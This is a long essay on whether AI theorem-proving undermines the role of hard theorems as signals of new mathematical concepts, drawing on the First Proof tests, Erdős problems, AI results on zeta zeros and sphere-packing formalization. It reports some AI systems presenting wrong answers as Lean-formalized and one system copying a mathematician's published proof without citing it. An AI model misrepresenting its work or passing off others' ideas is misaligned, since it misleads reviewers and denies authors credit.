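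Bessis's own definitions suggest why a profession might hesitate to reward definitions, since it can be hard to tell how original they are. In the essay, he says he crafted Definition 2.4, but in the preprint he credits Daan Krammer with introducing Garside categories and calls his own version "a simple variant". Definition 9.3 was his own, but he later found that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in another branch of mathematics. His contribution to the conjecture was clear, because six cases were open before his work and none were afterwards.

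Bessis says the theorem "permanently elevated" his status as a mathematician. *Eigenspace arrangements of reflection groups* (2012) listed the result as a theorem under his name while referees were still reviewing his paper. The preprint containing his definitions has a warning on its first page that some details and proofs are missing. Mathematicians have still cited it dozens of times, so his colleagues did notice the definitions. But he calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the much better mathematician who wrote the definitions.

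### The theorem as a signal

Bessis describes a hard theorem as a "cryptographic proof" of conceptual innovation, which works roughly like this example. Suppose someone claims to know two numbers that multiply to 8,051. If she names 83 and 97, anyone can quickly check the answer, although finding it takes much longer. When the number has hundreds of digits, a person without the secret has practically no chance of finding the factors, so whoever names them must have had the secret. In Bessis's comparison, the new concept is the secret and the theorem is the answer that others can check.

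Bessis's own theorem was hard to check. He recalls in a postscript that he submitted the paper in April 2007 and began revising it more than five years later. None of the referees could get through Section 11, which deals with G31, uses the divided categories and contains the paper's most original idea. For years, two letters from Deligne were the only sign that anybody believed the proof. Bessis rewrote the section at weekends while running his company, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the paper in 2015. Later papers, such as *On the K(π, 1)-problem for restrictions of complex reflection arrangements* (2017), cite that version. The paper survived partly because a few well-placed people took an interest in it, although the code is supposed to make such support unnecessary.

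The word "proof" is too strong in another way, because a hard theorem only makes it more likely that its author had a new concept. A better word is "signal", meaning something visible that accompanies a hidden quality because people without the quality can seldom produce it. How strong a signal a hard theorem is depends on how often people with a new concept prove one and how often people without a new concept do.

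An invented example shows how AI could weaken such a signal. Of 1,000 candidates for posts, 200 have a new concept. Each of them has a 50% chance of proving a hard theorem, while each of the other 800 has a 1% chance. AI then raises that 1% to 45% and changes nothing else.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates with a concept who prove a hard theorem | 100 | 100 |
| Candidates without a concept who prove one | 8 | 360 |
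| Share of theorem-provers who have a concept | 93% | 22% |

Before AI, if a committee hired only people who had proved hard theorems, more than nine in ten of them would also have had new concepts. With AI, that share is barely above the 20 per cent the committee would get by hiring at random. The candidates with new concepts are as good as ever, but a hard theorem no longer identifies them because so many others can now produce one.

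AI would presumably help the people with new concepts too. If it raised their chance of proving a hard theorem from 0.5 to 0.9, they would make up 180 of the 540 people who proved one, or one in three. That is better than 22 per cent but still far from 93. Their share depends on the ratio of their chance of proving the theorem to everyone else's. This ratio was 50 to 1 at the start, is about 1.1 to 1 in the table's second column, and is 2 to 1 if AI helps both groups. A committee could try to restore the old ratio by demanding harder theorems, but this works only while there are theorems that AI cannot prove for someone who has no new concept.

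The same figures show a weakness that the code had before AI. Half of the 200 candidates with a concept prove no hard theorem, and the committee cannot tell them apart from the 792 who have neither. Bessis might have been one of those 100 if he had left research a few years earlier, after writing down his definitions but before proving the conjecture.

These numbers illustrate the reasoning but are not evidence for it. Nobody has measured how often mathematicians with new concepts prove hard theorems, partly because nobody has a list of such mathematicians. The most important figure, 0.01, is premise 3 expressed as a number. The evidence for it has to come from what mathematicians say about their work.

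### Did concepts and theorems go together?

Bessis's best evidence comes from Scholze, who says he cares most about definitions. Scholze spent several months, or perhaps a year, looking for a name for the geometric objects he now calls diamonds, and then two or three years finding the right definition among many close variants. The proofs in the resulting paper were by far the easier part. But he adds that nobody can find the right definitions "by pure thought", because one has to notice a problem where progress will require a new concept.

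On this account, hard problems help mathematicians find concepts as well as show that they have found them. A person who is stuck on a problem can sometimes work out what is missing. Someone who gets the answer from a machine may never be stuck long enough to do this, which would be a loss even if the profession stopped rewarding theorems.

Scholze's career fits the honor code less neatly, because he won the profession's highest honour, the Fields Medal, though his great strength is definitions. Quanta Magazine's *The Oracle of Arithmetic* (2016) describes a 2010 rumour that a 22-year-old student in Bonn had redone in 37 pages a proof that had filled a 288-page book. The rumour stunned number theorists even though the result was already known, which suggests that they value more than new theorems. Jackson's account of the prize-winning work, *The Work of Peter Scholze*, praises him for bringing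 out a simplicity that nobody had seen before.

Jackson also praises Scholze's sense for which new concepts "will enable proofs of important concrete results", so the praise still depends partly on theorems. Mathematicians do seem to value definitions, but mostly once they can see what the definitions help prove. Bessis's "zero points" is therefore an exaggeration. It would be fairer to say that a definition earns its author little credit until someone, possibly someone else, uses it to prove a theorem. Scholze told Plus Magazine that he often lacks the words for what he wants to understand, and then sometimes finds a definition in another paper that "really clicks".

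A computer scientist who proves theorems for a living raised a harder objection in a comment on the essay. He often meets statements that take months or years to prove even though all the definitions are in place, because fitting the pieces together is difficult and can take a lot of creativity. The claim that proofs are the easy part once one has the right concepts sounded circular to him, like saying that proofs are easy once one has the proof.

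Bessis replied that fitting the pieces together usually takes more than brute force, and that someone who manages it may be relying on a concept they have not yet made explicit. If the right conceptual structure were later worked out, the proof might become a chain of trivial steps. He accepted that some fields could be computational by nature, though in his experience this is rare, and that some theorems, probably including the four-colour theorem, have no conceptual proof.

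The reply is plausible for many proofs, and Bessis's own Theorem 0.5 became easy once the language was right. But it is a weak defence of premise 3, because if every hard proof without a visible concept contains a hidden one, no proof could ever count against the premise. Even if the author had a hidden concept, others could do little with it until someone made it explicit, so the theorem alone was poor evidence of a contribution they could use. It seems more sensible to accept that a hard theorem was always stronger evidence of a new concept in some fields than in others. In a field where people without a new concept prove hard theorems with probability 0.2 instead of 0.01, the invented committee would find a concept behind only 38 per cent of its theorems, with no AI involved. Bessis worked in a part of mathematics where concepts and theorems are unusually closely linked, and he may be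 generalising from it.

Another reader, a mathematics professor, doubted that the code exists. He said the mathematicians he deals with, some of them very good, seem to care more about what a person contributes to their community, including teaching and conference talks. He conceded that he might see things differently if he were trying to settle famous conjectures. Bessis replied that customs may vary between communities. He said many mathematicians value teaching and exposition but still defer to theorems in certain situations, especially in hiring, and that there are hardly any large prizes or prestigious careers for anything else.

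This answer makes the claim narrower and better. Hardy and the professor can honestly disagree about whether mathematicians look down on exposition, because that is a question about attitudes, but there are records of who gets the posts and prizes. The economic part of Bessis's argument depends only on rewards being given for theorems, so it could hold even if many mathematicians admire good teachers.

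### What mathematicians were rewarded for before

Bessis writes that the system worked this way "for millennia", with theorems as the only thing that earned mathematicians a living. The short history in *Math after AI* makes this hard to believe. Barak writes that for centuries mathematicians typically lived on the patronage of rulers and nobles, as al-Khwarizmi did under the Abbasid caliphs, or had another occupation. Archimedes did military engineering and Fermat practised law. States began to pay people for pure research only from the seventeenth century onwards, through royal academies and research universities.

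For much of history, mathematicians also cared more about calculating and solving problems than about rigorous proof. Euclid and al-Khwarizmi are famous largely for organising results that were already known, which is close to what Hardy called work for second-rate minds. Barak concludes that the ways mathematicians are supported have changed before and can change again. He also thinks that theorem-proving has never crowded out everything else, because the current methods of evaluating researchers are, luckily, inefficient enough to let other kinds of work flourish.

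Barak's history weakens the suggestion that mathematics has always depended on this bargain. It doesn't weaken premise 3, which is about how people come to prove hard theorems, not how long they have been rewarded for it. A theorem economy a few centuries old is easier to imagine replacing than one as old as Euclid, so Bessis's warning becomes somewhat less frightening and his call for reform more realistic.

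Barak's most telling example is the equation-solving duel. In sixteenth-century Italy, mathematicians won jobs by solving equations that their rivals could not. Someone with a method for cubic equations could announce that x³ + 6x = 20 has the solution x = 2, and his opponent could check it by computing 8 + 12, without learning anything about the method. This was much closer to a cryptographic proof than a modern theorem is, because it showed that the winner had an idea without revealing it. He also had a reason to hide the idea so that he could win again, which is why the formula for the cubic stayed secret. A mathematician who claims a theorem today has to publish the proof. As long as people could rarely write such a proof without a new concept, they had to reveal the concept to get the reward.

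## The First Proof test and the answers latent in existing papers

Bessis's fourth premise is that AI can prove hard theorems without the new concepts that people needed to prove them. When he wrote the essay, his main evidence was the First Proof experiment of February 2026. The organisers have run it twice more since then, and AI systems have settled questions that had been open for decades, so there is now much more evidence to check the premise against.

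### Ten questions in February

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research, at most one from each of the eleven authors. They had already answered every question with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never put the proofs online or presented them in a talk. They posted encrypted proofs and promised to release them on 13 February, eight days after the questions. Until then, anyone could try the questions on an AI system, which was free to search the internet. The secrecy mattered because these systems search the literature so well that a question with a published answer would have tested their ability to search more than their ability to do mathematics.

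One of the questions is about networks in which every point has a number and each link has a score, the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. A group of points is called light if the links inside it account for at most a tenth of the total score, whatever the numbers are. In a network of 100 points with a link between every two of them, any ten points form a light group. The question is whether every network has a light group containing not too much less than a tenth of its points, and whether the same holds when a tenth is replaced throughout by a hundredth or any other fraction.

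Most of the questions were lemmas from longer works, and the authors said many were too minor to publish separately. They also chose to test only the "final and most well-specified stage" of research, when someone has already found the right question and the concepts for stating it. First Proof could therefore show whether a machine needed further concepts to answer a question, but not whether it would have invented the concepts used to state it.

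OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five of its model's answers as very likely correct. The company had counted a sixth until it read the organisers' comments. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia did slightly better. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that a majority of assessors accepted six of its answers. *RMA* (2026) describes a separate blind grading in which experts unanimously accepted five of the six and reached no verdict on the other. Publicly available models did much worse. They confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

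OpenAI's staff helped their model by suggesting that it retry strategies that had looked promising, asking it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and, for some questions, picking the best of several attempts. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objects that this was strictly against the rules. The organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules in the first batch and had not graded the answers, so the February scores are rough.

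Daniel Litt, a mathematician who has experimented with language models for years, counted six to eight correct answers across all attempts. He noticed that the literature already contained a more or less direct answer to question 10, and that question 9 was a minor variant of earlier work by one of the authors. OpenAI's model solved these two questions first, according to one of the company's researchers. Its other three answers came later in training. A proof sketch existed for a third question, but no model completed it.

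Litt's remarks on how the solutions read, which Bessis quotes at length, bear more directly on the premise than the scores do. The models produced an enormous amount of garbage, including wrong answers presented as formalized in Lean, and could not reliably detect their own nonsense. Even many correct solutions were so badly written that experts struggled to check them. Litt found that readers can usually identify the main ideas and obstacles in a human proof. Human authors also tend to introduce useful objects and terms, "while the models usually just plow ahead".

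This is good evidence that a proof can come without concepts that others can use, but weaker evidence that the model used no concepts to produce it. If Bessis is right that people can rely on concepts they have not made explicit, perhaps a language model can too. But a concept that stays hidden, whether in a person or a model, gives little help to a mathematician who wants to build on the proof.

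### The forecast of a perfect ten

Bessis forecast that the leading laboratories would score ten out of ten within a year. The later batches are a reasonable test of that forecast, because the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and gave each one 24 hours without human help.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | the entrants | the organisers | the organisers |
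| Best single system | 5 or 6 (Aletheia) | 6 (ProofCouncil) | 9 (ProofCouncil) |
| OpenAI's model | 5, with some human help | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Questions that at least one system answered | 6 to 8 (Litt's count) | 7 | 10 |

For the June batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, had thirty experts referee the answers much as they would for a journal. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls commercial models many times and checks their work, gave passing answers to six questions. Errors in OpenAI's service prevented it from answering another, which the organisers thought it would probably have got right too. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, therefore gave the best score as six or seven. The total of seven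 in the table's last row combines the results of four systems, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading it as the score of any one of them.

First Proof (2026) announced that in October ProofCouncil scored nine and GPT-6 Astra seven, and that every question had a correct answer from at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores. MerLean, a second academic entry, scored four. Siege, Anthropic's entry, scored three and declined to answer five questions, a sensible choice because new rules deducted marks for wrong answers. Humanize, which runs on a model that anyone can download, scored zero.

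So no single system has scored a perfect ten, and the one that came closest belongs to academics, although First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that it uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Still, Bessis's forecast looks good, perhaps cautious. He gave the laboratories a year and assumed equally difficult questions, but the October batch came after eight months and allowed proofs more than twice as long. While preparing the June batch, the organisers also tried the candidate problems on several leading models, none of which solved any of the ten they chose. The next batch is due in January 2027.

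A score out of ten leaves a lot out. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) presents the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks for the tool, its cost, the amount of supervision, the tasks, how often it succeeds, and how well. ProofCouncil's October run cost $1,888 for ten problems and had no supervision. It answered nine correctly, but reviewers gave a third of its answers negative marks for exposition. On this evidence, AI systems learned to prove things faster than they learned to explain them, as Bessis expected.

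### From a lemma to a theory

Bessis warned that a perfect score would mean less than the public might think. He described an ocean between a technical lemma and a serious paper, another between a serious paper and a breakthrough, another between a breakthrough and work worthy of a Fields Medal, and several more beyond that. Abouzaid and colleagues give the Poincaré conjecture as an example of how much can come before a famous proof. Before Grigori Perelman's stunning proof, Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change.

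AI crossed several of these oceans in 2026, and its progress on Paul Erdős's problems shows how quickly. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of problems that vary widely in difficulty. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several that Liu says mathematicians generally regard as low-hanging fruit. In February, Aletheia solved four open problems on its own in a study of 700 Erdős problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had stood for about 80 years. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, said he would recommend the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the Erdős problems, considered the ten results that OpenAI announced in August even more significant.

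In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, judged at least three of the results to be at Fields Medal level. On 20 November, as Liu reports, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude and released in Lean. Within ten months of the first batch, AI had gone from proving lemmas to answering some of the hardest questions mathematicians had ever asked. It has not yet built the kind of theories in which people ask such questions.

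AI still fails far more often than it succeeds on hard open problems chosen by somebody else. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 of the 652 Erdős problems open in August, favouring interesting and difficult ones, and gave five AI systems $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom built the test partly because companies announce their successes but not their failures. OpenAI's October release did give a number of attempts. It amounts to results on about 9 per cent of the problems, and some of those results settle only special cases.

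### What counts as the Overhang

In the spring, Litt had wondered why the models were not proving amazing theorems all the time, as a person with their abilities almost certainly would. Bessis answered that machines and people do mathematics in entirely different ways. A professional mathematician has typically read a few hundred articles out of millions, less than 0.1 per cent, while a model can train on all of them. That gives the model a great advantage when the missing part of a proof is already in print.

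Bessis uses the term "Overhang" for the results that people could obtain by connecting already published ideas, but haven't yet. For example, a concept that one mathematician invented for another purpose might solve a problem that someone else posed, without anyone having noticed. The Overhang grows when mathematicians publish new concepts and problems, and shrinks when someone makes a connection.

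A literature search, by contrast, finds an answer that somebody has already published in full. Erdős Problem 397 appeared to be one of the AI successes of January 2026 until people recognised it as a question from a 2012 Chinese test for selecting an Olympiad team. That result was never in the Overhang, because no one had to connect existing results to reach it.

Plagiarism is a failure to give credit, and it can happen inside the Overhang or outside it. For the June batch, Richard Schwartz of Brown University posed a variant of his own theorem about Möbius bands, the loops made by joining the ends of a paper strip after a half-twist. He had proved that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. He changed the setting so that a machine could not just quote this theorem. Three systems solved the problem by translating his published proof into the new setting,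 so their result was a clear case of the Overhang. ProofCouncil's answer also followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, and never cited it. Citing Schwartz would have resolved the plagiarism, but the idea would still have come from his paper.

Ordinary synthesis, as in a survey article or textbook, arranges known results so that readers can see how they fit together. It can be harder than spotting a single connection, but it doesn't have to settle any open question. There are many degrees between copying an answer and inventing a theory, and Adamczewski and Bloom credit Terence Tao with pointing out that recombining known techniques can be legitimate research. Bessis agrees. He thinks most published research sits "comfortably within the Overhang" and doesn't mean this as an insult.

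Bessis's examples differ in how much work remained once the connection was found. The other construction that turned out to match his divided Garside categories came from algebraic K-theory, which studies number-like systems by attaching groups to them. Bökstedt, Hsiang and Madsen had already found a way to subdivide a category due to Alain Connes. Bessis's own version had felt like a stroke of genius to him, but he now thinks a good language model might have found the formal similarity early and reached the result before he did.

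René Descartes connected algebra and geometry by describing points with coordinates. To find where a diagonal line meets a circle, a geometer once had to draw a figure and reason about it. With coordinates, the line can be written as y = x and the circle as x² + y² = 50. Substituting gives 2x² = 50, so they meet at (5, 5) and (−5, −5). Such problems became routine, but the connection depended on a new concept, the coordinate system.

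John McKay noticed that 196,883 + 1 = 196,884. The first number comes from the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries, and is the smallest number of dimensions in which the group can act without leaving everything fixed. 196,884 is a coefficient in a series from the theory of modular forms, which are highly symmetrical functions important in number theory. Nobody knew of any link between the two subjects, and the idea seemed so absurd that mathematicians called it "moonshine". Richard Borcherds won a Fields Medal in 1998 for proving that the link was real. McKay's observation could be made with two papers and simple addition, but explaining why the numbers were related took new kinds of algebra.

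Only the K-theory case among the three fits the definition well. Bessis uses "connecting the dots" to mean finding an existing answer, building a connection that did not exist, and noticing a coincidence that someone else must explain. A model that can do the first may be unable to do the others.

### From 41.6 to 67.2 per cent

The clearest AI example comes from Anthropic's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. The Riemann zeta function turns one complex number into another, and the places where it gives zero encode how the primes are distributed. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in the strip lie on its centre line, called the critical line. A weaker goal is to prove that at least a certain percentage of them do in the long run, as they are counted up to greater and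 greater heights. Over the decades mathematicians had raised this guaranteed share to 41.6 per cent, and Claude raised it to 67.2 per cent.

According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The copies also searched 54 papers to check that nobody had already published the result.

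The proof draws on several lines of earlier work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are distributed along the line, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. His techniques therefore couldn't be used to prove that 67 per cent of the zeros are on the line, because the hypothesis already assumes that all of them are. More recently Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, found ways to use the techniques without that assumption. Claude combined their work with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

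The other main ingredient is a quadratic form that goes back to André Weil. A quadratic form is a rule that turns coordinates into a single number. For example, x² − y² is positive along the x-axis and negative along the y-axis. In the version Claude used, zeros on the critical line produce positive directions and zeros off the line produce negative ones. Claude could not inspect the zeros one by one, so to show that many are on the line, it had to estimate how many directions of each kind there are.

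A simple puzzle shows how such an estimate is possible. Suppose ten unknown numbers, some perhaps negative, add up to 8, and their squares add up to 10. The positive ones must add up to at least 8, and their squares to at most 10. If there were six or fewer positive numbers, their squares would add up to at least 8²/6, or about 10.7, which is more than 10. So at least seven of the numbers are positive. Claude used a similar inequality, with two totals that number theorists can calculate from the primes.

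According to Anthropic, the new step was to treat the whole space at once, including both positive and negative directions, and to let the quadratic form be non-diagonal. A diagonal form like x² − y² has a separate term for each coordinate, while a form like xy multiplies the coordinates together. Anthropic calls the step "courage" and says that Claude then "simply writes down an inequality". It reports no new kind of mathematical object. The earlier papers were about the same function and often the same zeros, and any specialist could have put the pieces together, but none had. Dan Goldston, one of the two outside experts who examined Claude's paper, had co-written some of those papers.

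This makes the result a very pure case of the Overhang. But it does not quite fit Litt's picture of a model that ploughs ahead, because people can state the new step in a sentence and try it elsewhere. The Lean proof that Claude produced with another Anthropic employee confirms only that the theorem is true, and the evidence for the step's originality is mainly Anthropic's own description.

### A conjecture about points in the plane

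OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is harder to classify. The problem is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. Shrinking the grid so that distance 5 becomes distance 1 gives more. Because 3² + 4² = 5², each point away from the edge then has twelve others at distance 1, four straight along the grid and eight reached by moving three steps one way and four the other, which gives about 6n pairs in a large grid.

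Grids with still better distances make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of n points could do much better. In his formula, the maximum number of pairs is n to the power 1 + o(1), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Finding larger and larger sets of points in which the exponent stays above 1 by some fixed amount is enough to disprove this.

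The OpenAI model found such sets with tools from algebraic number theory. The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model used other number systems, called number fields, and an argument that goes back to Golod and Shafarevich. These tools were decades old, so the disproof could arguably be placed in the Overhang. But they came from a subject far from plane geometry, while Claude's zeta result combined papers by specialists in the same field. Liu writes that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal because the method is new, and nine of them wrote an explanation of it.

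Days later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. Models from two companies had reached much the same answer after training on much the same literature. This is only weak evidence that the answer was already latent there, because people can also make major conceptual progress independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, which Bessis cites as an example of such progress.

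The unit distance result suggests that the Overhang does not explain everything AI can do, since the connection seems to have been original mathematics. Premise 4 allows for this, because it claims that AI can prove hard theorems without new concepts, not that AI never has any.

### Can any result fall outside it?

Every proof uses earlier definitions and theorems, so once a proof exists, a sceptic can find each of its parts in print and declare that the machine only put them together. Nobody could refute this, but the sceptic could say the same of nearly every human theorem. If all possible AI results belong to the Overhang, we learn nothing about AI by placing a result there. Bessis exposes himself to this objection when he writes that nobody can say for sure whether the remaining seven February questions were really open, and when he counts Descartes as someone who connected the dots.

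A stricter definition would help. A result could count as part of the Overhang only if an expert who has been told which published ideas to connect would find the steps between them routine. A result would fall outside if its proof needs a new definition or lemma that experts do not find routine. By this standard, Descartes's coordinates are outside and Claude's zeta result is probably inside, though specialists might disagree about the step that Anthropic calls courage.

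Experts would also have to make the judgement before they know what the AI has done. Abouzaid and colleagues came close to this in June, when they had each contributor write down in advance what was new in the human solution and how hard the problem was. If AI succeeds mainly by harvesting the Overhang, it should do well on problems whose pieces were already published and badly on those for which the contributors needed a new idea.

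Some of the June results fit this pattern. Schwartz said in advance that a machine could succeed by recognising that his paper was relevant and translating the proof, and three systems succeeded that way. Larry Guth of MIT set a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes and described the main novelty as a new way to tell two similar problems apart. No system solved Guth's problem. A referee wrote that the best attempt contained some of his ideas but not the most novel one.

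On a problem from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, by contrast, all four systems missed a connection to existing papers. Some weights add up to 1, and each is kept with probability p, independently of the others. The problem was to find the values of p for which the total kept is at least p, with probability at least p. With a single weight this is true for every p, because the whole weight is kept with probability exactly p. With two equal weights and p = 0.6, both have to be kept to reach 0.6, and the chance of that is only 0.36. The contributors wrote that the most important part of their proof was noticing a link to a conjecture by Manickam, Miklós and Singhi, on which other mathematicians had already published partial results. A machine with the whole literature should find this kind of connection. ProofCouncil passed anyway, with a partial answer that included a family of values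 of p the referees thought was new.

Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy described their solution to another problem as "rather novel" and said it had taken them four or five months. Two AI systems produced essentially flawless proofs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro followed the same general strategy as Greene and McCoy, but one referee described its proof as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". If Greene and McCoy were right about the novelty, the systems' success counts against the Overhang as an explanation. ChatGPT's proof is also the best single piece of evidence for premise 4, since it establishes the theorem without the concepts. The premise could therefore be true even if the Overhang is small.

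Abouzaid and colleagues concluded that AI systems tended to do best on problems that resembled results in the literature, even though they had tried to exclude any problem that a closely related published proof would solve. The Overhang thus seems to describe a real tendency with many exceptions.

Researchers could test the idea more directly by training two versions of a model, one of them without certain papers. If the version trained without Bombieri's paper, or anything based on it, still reached 67.2 per cent, the result would not depend on connecting that paper with the others. This would be expensive. A cheaper test would be to keep giving new models the same list of open problems, such as the 68 that Bloom chose. If models were only finding connections in a fixed literature, they should eventually stop solving new problems on the list, though a stronger model might find connections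 that a weaker one missed.

### If machines emptied it

Even if all AI results came from the Overhang, it isn't obvious that mathematicians should mind. A solution that sits unnoticed in two papers helps nobody, and Bessis himself calls the discoveries to come "unambiguously exciting". Someone who wants to know where the zeros of the zeta function are will welcome the 67.2 per cent result, wherever it came from.

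Machine searches of the literature might also benefit the theorem economy. If machines had searched thoroughly without solving a problem, a person who then solved it without AI would very likely have had a new idea. The theorem would again be a strong signal, perhaps stronger than before, because a mathematician could no longer earn the same credit by happening on the right two papers. But committees would have to know how thoroughly machines had been tested on a problem, and the list of unsolved problems would change with each new model.

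Bessis worries about who will replenish the stock of latent answers. A mathematician who makes a connection usually introduces new concepts and problems, which create further connections for others to find. A machine that gives only the answer uses up some of the stock and adds little to it. He imagines a "sad new deal" in which people patiently prepare the literature and AI systems prove every theorem before they can. The two results above are more encouraging, since mathematicians wrote explanations of both proofs that can give others new ideas. But nine people spent time on the unit distance proof alone, and OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October.

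The Overhang is also where young mathematicians learn to do research. Bessis notes that sensible supervisors give doctoral students problems with accessible strategies, and he thinks ordinary published research serves partly to keep the community in mental training. Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli of the University of Maryland, who set the last of the June problems, estimated that a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student would need two or three weeks to find and write up the proof. No system produced a passing proof in June, but two already had a workable approach. A student who got the finished proof from a machine would be done weeks sooner but would miss most of the training.

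## When a correct proof is of use to other mathematicians

Some AI proofs from 2026 are certainly correct, because Lean has checked every step, but hardly anyone can read them. Bessis says that unintelligible proofs are not "accretive", meaning that they add nothing later mathematicians can understand and build on. He expects formalized mathematics to split into two layers: Mathlib, which people curate and can read, and what he calls "Mathslop", a library of results known to be correct through proofs that no human has understood.

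A proof would move from Mathslop to Mathlib through "canonization", Alex Kontorovich's word for turning a one-off formal proof into general, reusable library mathematics. Bessis quotes him as saying that this work is extremely difficult and often changes the definitions and sometimes even the statement of the theorem.

### Correct, readable and reusable

An accretive proof is both readable and reusable. A proof can have either property without the other, and it can have either without being correct. Suppose a child finds the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one at a time. The answer, 5,050, is correct and anyone can follow the working, but the working is little help in adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. A better proof pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The same idea works for any list of this kind.

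A wrong proof can be readable and reusable. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. But Kempe's trick of swapping two colours along a chain of neighbouring countries was sound. Heawood used it to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken relied on it when they proved the four-colour theorem.

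In Lean, a proof can be reusable without being readable. Someone who uses a lemma from a library only has to know what it states, so a messy proof doesn't matter to them as long as the lemma is general enough and easy to find.

Correctness is also a narrower property than it sounds. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, a thread that Poiroux opened in 2025, Jason Rute gave a tiny example:

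```
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

Lean treats the numbers in this theorem as whole numbers by default, and its division of whole numbers drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0. The theorem therefore means that 0 is less than 1, though it looks like the statement that a half is less than one. It is correct, but it won't help anyone who needs a fact about a half.

### The sphere-packing dispute

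Bessis's main example is the formalization of Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing theorem. In 2016 Viazovska proved that the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions is to centre them on the points of the E₈ lattice. These are the points whose eight coordinates are either all whole numbers or all halfway between whole numbers, and add up to an even number. The balls fill about 25 per cent of the space (exactly π⁴/384).

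*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) outlines Viazovska's proof that no sphere packing in eight dimensions is denser than E₈. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed in 2003 that certain functions give upper limits on the density of any packing. Such a function must not be positive at distances of 1 or more from the centre, and its Fourier transform, which describes it as a combination of waves, must never be negative. Viazovska constructed a "magic" function whose limit is exactly π⁴/384, the density of E₈. Her proof was accretive in Bessis's sense, since within days she and four colleagues used similar techniques to solve the problem in 24 dimensions.

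The Sphere Packing Project has published its own history of the formalization. Sidharth Hariharan was an undergraduate on exchange in Lausanne when he met Viazovska in November 2023, after a talk about Lean. He hoped to learn her proof by formalizing it with her. They started in early 2024, and Viazovska wrote the first version of a "blueprint", a detailed plan that breaks the proof into small steps. Others soon joined, including Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student who had found a more algebraic proof of the last step. The team used Lee's version because it looked easier to formalize.

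In June 2025 the team opened the project to the public, and that autumn Math Inc. got in touch. Its system Gauss had already filled 30 gaps in the formal proof, including an integral that had held the team up for months. The company contributed some of these results and then went quiet, and the team assumed it had lost interest. In a December talk in Italy, Hariharan and Viazovska openly invited AI companies to take part.

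On the evening of 29 January 2026, Math Inc.'s chief executive, Jesse Han, emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee. They met the next morning with Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral supervisor. Han asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. When Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, Han told him that Gauss had already finished it.

The team checked that Gauss hadn't altered any definitions, that it had used only Lean's standard axioms, and that the code contained no obvious tricks for fooling the checker. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, however long, which answers a commenter's objection under Bessis's essay that nobody can tell which assumptions an unreadable proof depends on. While the team was still checking, Gauss completed dimension 24 as well. The two sides announced the results together on 23 February.

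According to Math Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), the team had expected the remaining work on dimension 8 to take six months, and Gauss did it in five days. For dimension 24, Gauss started from the original paper. The 200,000 lines that Bessis calls an orphaned "blob" cover both dimensions and include the code people had written. The code was 500,000 lines long at its peak.

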